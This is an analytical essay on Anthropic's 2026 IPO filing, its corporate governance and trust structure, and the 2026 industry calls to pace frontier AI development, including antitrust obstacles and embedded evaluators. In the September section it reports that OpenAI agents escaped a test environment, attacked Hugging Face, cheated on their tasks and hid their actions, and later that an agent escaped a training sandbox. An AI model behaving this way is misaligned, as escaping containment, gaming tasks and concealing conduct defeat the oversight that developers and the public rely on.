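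Anthropic was more informative about using AI in its own research. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It said that models pursuing aims it did not intend could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure such problems "may decline". These statements describe how the company already operates, and a cautious customer might hold them against it.

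Anthropic also updated this part of the filing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2 the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Eight days later it said that it had met the threshold. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to make such corrections, because calling something a possibility after it has happened can mislead investors. Anthropic would have faced less legal pressure to correct a blog post.

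Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. By his reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will adopt the rest of its plan for pacing only if the whole industry does. If his summary is right, Anthropic admitted more starkly here than in most of its public statements how much its choices depend on its rivals, because it told prospective investors that competition was pushing it towards automated AI research, the capability for which its safety policy recommends the strictest precautions.

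Amodei sounded less conditional on the day the shares began trading. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He did not mention waiting for rivals. Investors suing over this promise would have to prove that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is much harder than suing over a prospectus. Anthropic therefore made its bolder promise where breaking it would carry less legal risk, although its pause on general releases eleven days later is some evidence that he meant it.

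Anthropic told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had to "balance" its mission with profit and the interests of people its conduct affects. It did not promise to put its mission before profit. It also listed among its main advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", a phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors would welcome the idea that safety and commercial success help each other, but the phrase doesn't specify what Anthropic would do when the two conflict.

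### The 2023 pitch to private investors

Anthropic was less guarded in a fundraising deck that TechCrunch described in April 2023. It said it wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the time, and that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". In the same deck, quoted earlier, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up.

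A month before TechCrunch's report, Anthropic had said publicly that it did not want to speed up AI progress. It could have believed both that and its pitch to investors if it expected others to set the pace and planned to keep up with them, but the pitch described a permanent lead. The deck is better evidence of Anthropic's ambitions than of its forecasting. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told public investors in 2026 that its rivals might still beat it.

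### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since it was founded. Delaware's corporate statute requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy their duties when making a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

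Many decisions could pass this test. In a hypothetical case, a board can release a model now for a profit of $10 billion and a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. Waiting three months would cut the profit to $8 billion and the risk to 1 per cent, while waiting a year would cut them to $3 billion and 0.5 per cent. Informed and honest directors could defend any of these choices. A court might intervene if they had ignored the risk altogether, but it would not choose the release date.

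The wording of Anthropic's charter would not help a judge much either. In 2021 the company's stated purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). It later changed this to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could cite either purpose to justify a delay or a launch.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They normally need 2 per cent of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, so 2 per cent would cost $30 billion. Under the $2 million threshold, a wealthy safety campaigner could buy enough shares to sue, but might not win. People whom a model might harm cannot use this rule unless they own enough shares, because directors owe them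 no duty under it.

The reporting duty is also light. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its public benefit, but it can choose its own measures and need not hire an outside auditor. Anthropic goes further and publishes a public report every year. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". One of the report's five goals is to make AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law", which is sensible for a company worried about careless rivals. But Anthropic judges its own progress, as it does with its safety roadmap.

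The legal form matters most when someone wants to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for it in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. The difference is smaller in everyday decisions, because an ordinary company such as Google can also delay a model by arguing that an accident would hurt its shareholders.

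A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped that status by May 2024. By then Musk was already suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. SpaceX, which later absorbed xAI, gave him shares with extra votes before its IPO in June 2026. Anthropic's founders also kept control through special shares, but they must share power with a trust.

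### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's five classes of stock separate voting rights from financial rights. The table follows the descriptions in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
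| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the company's seven directors by itself, and the ordinary voting shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee of the board must approve both the appointment and any removal. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control this committee. News reports often say that the trust chooses four directors, which overstates its control.

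The founders therefore cannot fill the seventh seat themselves, but they could probably keep the trust's candidate out of it. A vacancy could leave the board split three to three. Before the IPO, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If that rule survived the listing, Amodei would benefit from an empty seat in any dispute with the trust's directors.

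The founders can also help to abolish the trust. NPR reports that this would take the consent of all seven, plus a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block this route. Mowshowitz says more simply that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to gain power over time and to run the company once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

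This arrangement differs greatly from the one before the IPO. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Anthropic has now published the trust agreement, and investors can no longer end the trust without the founders. The trust is now better protected from outside investors, but it depends more on the seven founders, who each own over $20 billion of Anthropic's stock. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which should reduce their personal financial temptation but not remove it.

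Anthropic justified the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the seven do not include Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder.

### A delayed model, and a released one

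Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would be very profitable, but its board holds it back for three months of safety tests. Meanwhile, OpenAI launches a similar model and wins many of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's shares fall by 10 per cent, a loss of $150 billion if the company was worth $1.5 trillion. The table shows who could challenge the delay, and who could challenge an immediate release.

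| Challenger | If the board delays | If the board releases |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder with $2 million of stock | Can sue, but must show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational | Can sue, with the same burden |
| Investors who lost money | Can sue if Anthropic misled them about the launch | Can sue if Anthropic misled them about the risks |
| The founders | Can replace the three directors they control | Can do the same |
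| The trust | Can replace its own directors, but has little reason to | Can replace its own directors, but cannot recall the model |
| People the model might harm | Have nothing to challenge | Cannot enforce the mission, but may be able to sue once someone is hurt |

A lawsuit over the delay would probably fail. The directors could produce the test results, explain their concerns and point out that the law required them to consider people other than shareholders. Shareholders would also struggle to claim that they had not been warned, because Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that its assessments might lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

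But the directors would also face pressure outside court. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a three-month delay would cause it to miss them. If it did, Google might win customers from Anthropic and also gain a reason to withhold funding.

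Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $45 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and it lost $567 million on its operations. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand even before the IPO, so a delay would not bankrupt the company. But a long series of delays might leave it paying for computing power it had expected new models to use.

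Sharma recommends that boards model the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. This is good advice for a company with Anthropic's mission. If the board knows in advance that the company can afford to delay the launch, managers will find it harder to argue otherwise in the final week before launch.

A lawsuit against an early release would face the same lenient test. The directors could argue that the model would help scientists and patients, that they had studied the risks, and that OpenAI was about to release something similar. A campaigner with $2 million of shares could force the directors to defend this reasoning in court, but would need evidence that they had barely considered the danger or had a conflict of interest. The campaigner would also need to sue before the launch, since a judge can't undo the effects of a model that millions of people have already used.

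The trust could respond to a reckless release by replacing its directors, but Gadinis points out that it cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. If the trustees failed to do their job, ordinary investors would struggle to make them. Sharma reports that, among investors, only those who have held at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year can enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce it, but they might be the ones at fault.

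The decision might not reach the board, because Anthropic's safety policy normally leaves it to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board. On paper, the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit has a clearer power to stop a release.

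### Will these structures hold?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the structures are strong and considers this a problem. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026), he warned investors in July that "mission" directors controlled both companies and could sacrifice profits without answering to shareholders. He compared them to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker Unilever bought in 2000. Those directors could protect the brand's social mission whatever it cost Unilever, and Fried calls the result a spectacular failure.

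Fried says that such missions "allow—or require" directors to give up profit. The law allows Anthropic's directors to do this but doesn't require it. "Require" fits OpenAI better, because its agreement with California makes the mission the only thing its directors may consider on safety and security. In an earlier paper with Idan Reiter, Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because investors could end the trust. Investors can no longer do that without the founders, so by the paper's reasoning the structure is now worse for them. The change helps anyone who wants the mission to survive a fall in the share price.

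Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how these companies behave. Lévesque argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal structures but all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. This is plausible because computing power is expensive, and a company that must keep raising money must also keep its investors happy. But it is too sweeping as a rule. Anthropic lost government business in 2026 after it refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It may have gained customers and recruits by refusing, but it would have been hard to predict that the refusal would be profitable.

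Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard Law School, is more worried about an alliance between the founders and employees. He told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to hold a model back for extra tests, the founders and employees could "neutralize their control rights". NPR puts the employees' combined stake at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Many of them joined because they cared about safety, but the IPO has made delays much more expensive for them.

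OpenAI's history supports this worry. On November 17, 2023, its non-profit board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode didn't directly test what would happen if a board delayed a model. But it showed that a board can have the right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it if employees would rather leave than accept it.

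Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the public must either trust or not trust Anthropic's trustees and founders to balance society's interests properly. This explains how Fried and Lévesque can disagree so sharply, since the law permits both directors whom shareholders cannot control, as Fried describes, and companies that follow the market anyway, as Lévesque does.

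In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because of its public benefit duties, yet the company went on to raise a record $81.3 billion in its share sale. Those investors may believe that being careful will be good for business, or they may doubt that Anthropic will stay careful once it becomes expensive. The price they paid doesn't show which.

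## What did the 2026 calls to slow down concede, and what did the companies then do?

Between June and November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI called for slower AI development or endorsed someone else's call. Several admitted that commercial pressure makes caution harder, and most of what they proposed depended on rivals, governments or China. But Anthropic and OpenAI took some steps alone. Each delayed work on its most advanced models, and OpenAI shelved one it had planned to release. Both also launched stronger models that autumn.

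### June and July: asking for brakes

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that it did not want to pause alone because a single laboratory's pause would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation needed. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought checking would be hard because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

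This was franker about the incentives than Demis Hassabis's answer at Davos in January, when he said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. His answer fits an assurance game, but a developer that would gain by secretly breaking an agreement is in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark pointed out that nuclear powers had limited their weapons despite fierce rivalry. In the same month, Dario Amodei called for government enforcement (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

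In July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that automation. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it contains no commitments by the signatories.

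Many signatories held senior positions, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By signing the statement, they admitted that the pace of AI development puts pressure on them, but not that they help to set it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

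### September 12

Two events made the question of slowing down urgent. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

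OpenAI was both slowing down and speeding up. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on August 20 that the company was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a big step toward AGI. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

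Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He called for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable AI swarm could take over the whole internet. He admitted that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outsiders confirm the result, without halting training.

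His plan had three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

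*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how three competitors replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis said that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Only Altman promised anything. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called embedded evaluators a great idea and said of OpenAI, "we will do the same."

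The replies were easy to make and committed nobody to slowing down. Musk's was the least informative, because in 2023 he had both signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and started xAI.

Amodei's plan depends heavily on China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, since any longer delay would let the Chinese projects pull ahead. He hoped that pacing might give "an extra year or two". But in November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On those figures, democracies could gain at most a year by themselves. A second year would require an agreement with China, or export controls that widened the lead.

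ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This argument is more convincing if both sides slow down than if only one does.

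President Trump rejected the idea on September 14, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. But Altman asked the UN Security Council that month for shared international standards, so he still supported the position in some form after the president's attack.

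### November: the first numbers

The September statements did not specify how much slower anyone should go. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to address this, in quite different ways.

Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. It describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty about the next fragment fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

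Publishing these scores was a concession because, as Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But Pachocki thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting this disadvantage and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

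On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman used this measure to propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they left open where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

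OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI is therefore arguing that rivals should keep competing below an agreed ceiling. This is easier to reconcile with running a business than a general slowdown would be, but it gives each company a reason to reach the ceiling first.

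Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises his two objections. First, each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Second, if developers cap only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. He cited OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index.

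A neutral body could address the first objection by keeping one secret test for everyone. The second objection is more serious, because a company could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable model.

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. He asked Congress for five things: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds that developers could not pass without better safeguards. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones.

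Anthropic began doing some of this on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait will probably delay research very little, because Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would then take about 9 with the new one, so researchers would lose about 5 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 20 to 30.

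In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the offer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would make AI unstoppable, and generously assumes that all progress would stop during each wait. Even then, the world would gain only 84 days, or 28 on the illustration above. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally delay doing so, and he objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do too.

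The table sets the statements side by side.

| Statement | Admission about competition | Promised alone | Conditional | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead | No pause | Any pause: several developers and countries, with checks | A reliable way to check |
| Employees, July | Every company and country is under pressure not to slow alone | Nothing | Tools for pacing: help from the US government | When anyone should slow down |
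| Amodei, September 12 | Commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom | Embedded evaluators | Slower progress: other developers, government help and China | The new speed |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 12 | None in their replies | Embedded evaluators (Altman only) | Nothing specific | Almost everything |
| OpenAI, November 30 | Pausing had "a real competitive cost" | Not to build superintelligence at the expense of human control | Capability limits: agreement among developers | The first limit, the referee and the penalty |
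| Amodei, November 30 | Being ahead "accelerates the field" | A 14-day wait, a training delay and a release pause | The 60-to-90-day wait: a law for all frontier developers | How much safety progress would end the delays |

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI acted first. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. That month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

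OpenAI refused to sell a model that failed its safety standards, but this barely slowed its releases to customers. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

Altman made a larger financial sacrifice. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November. OpenAI's delay is hard to interpret because a public offering so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have exposed the company to awkward questions, and AI shares fell in the week after the September statements.

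OpenAI was also short of computing power. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That same week, Altman told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. A company without enough chips for its customers gives up less by delaying a training run, but the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved a finished model.

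Anthropic released its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, and its shares began trading ten days later. It announced its delays on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from model-building to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

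The training delay is the hardest part to reconcile with Kaplan's February argument that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. Amodei noted that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. Some of the work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since better security protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

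Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have approved of its caution in delaying, but rumours were also circulating that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is poor evidence of what the delay will cost.

Other companies are harder to assess. Musk and Hassabis made no specific promises on September 12. Meta, whose AI chief scientist had signed the July statement, introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12.

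### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their promise about embedded evaluators, at least broadly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

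OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors are there by law and are backed by the threat of fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority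 METR has over it.

Karpf is right that embedded evaluators lack authority, since they can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. They can still be useful, because a company that makes false claims about its safety work now risks being contradicted by people who have seen that work. Amodei has moved towards Karpf's position. In November he proposed that governments or licensed testers should be able to block both releases and internal training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted such testing to be mandatory.

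Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, after promising embedded evaluators but before announcing them, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

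OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI was justified, its staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

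### Why can't the companies just agree?

Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging". The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agreed to release no new flagship model for six months, customers would go without better products, and none of the three would worry about losing them to the other two. A cartel trying to save money on research might make the same agreement. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good.

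Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down would need a better argument than the engineers had. They would have more freedom to share information about accidents or agree on a technical test, since neither limits what anyone sells.

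A company may slow down alone for any reason, and several may slow down at once if each decides independently. They may also lobby together for a law. If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days, they would be obeying the law instead of making a deal, and none would lose ground to the others. This may be one reason Amodei concentrated on legislation in November.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Altman's phrases "I agree with Dario" and "we will do the same" could suggest coordination between competitors. But he was promising to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit output, and endorsing a policy is different from agreeing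 to carry it out. The subscribers would need evidence of a private understanding. *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, published by The Information, reports that Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals that "the industry has discussed". The subscribers might cite that report, although companies may lawfully discuss what to ask of governments.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before working on safety. Both can be right, because OpenAI can delay its own models today but cannot agree with Anthropic on a common delay without antitrust risk.

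A waiver would protect such an agreement, but companies could also use the protected talks about release dates to divide up customers or shut out smaller rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from guidance what officials are likely to prosecute, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, so it might not be enough for a company that fears being sued.

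Governments have so far encouraged safety measures more than they have enforced them. Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators across the industry. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). Even with common limits on risk, an agreement without Google could not set the industry's pace of development.

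### Alarm, regulation or a protected lead?

Observers have explained the calls to slow down in three main ways. Some believe the leaders are frightened. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected an attempt to shape regulation. Others think Anthropic wants to protect its lead.

Most of the evidence that the alarm was sincere comes from what people did before the public calls to slow down began. OpenAI was already slowing development in August, weeks before Amodei's essay. Coxon gave up his job. OpenAI published figures that helped its competitors, and later shelved a model. But the same companies kept releasing powerful systems. Amodei argues that stopping completely is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. That is a reason not to stop, but it doesn't show that 14 days is the right length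 for a wait.

Late on September 12, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. The timing gave his suspicion some support, because the midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

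By November both companies had partly met Sacks's challenge, since each had delayed work without waiting for a law. Amodei's proposals also fit regulatory capture poorly. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with them, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small competitors. But Karpf is right that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic less than its rivals, even if it was good for everyone else.

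Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked others to slow down, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. A common slowdown would tend to keep the companies in their existing order, and Amodei himself promoted coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

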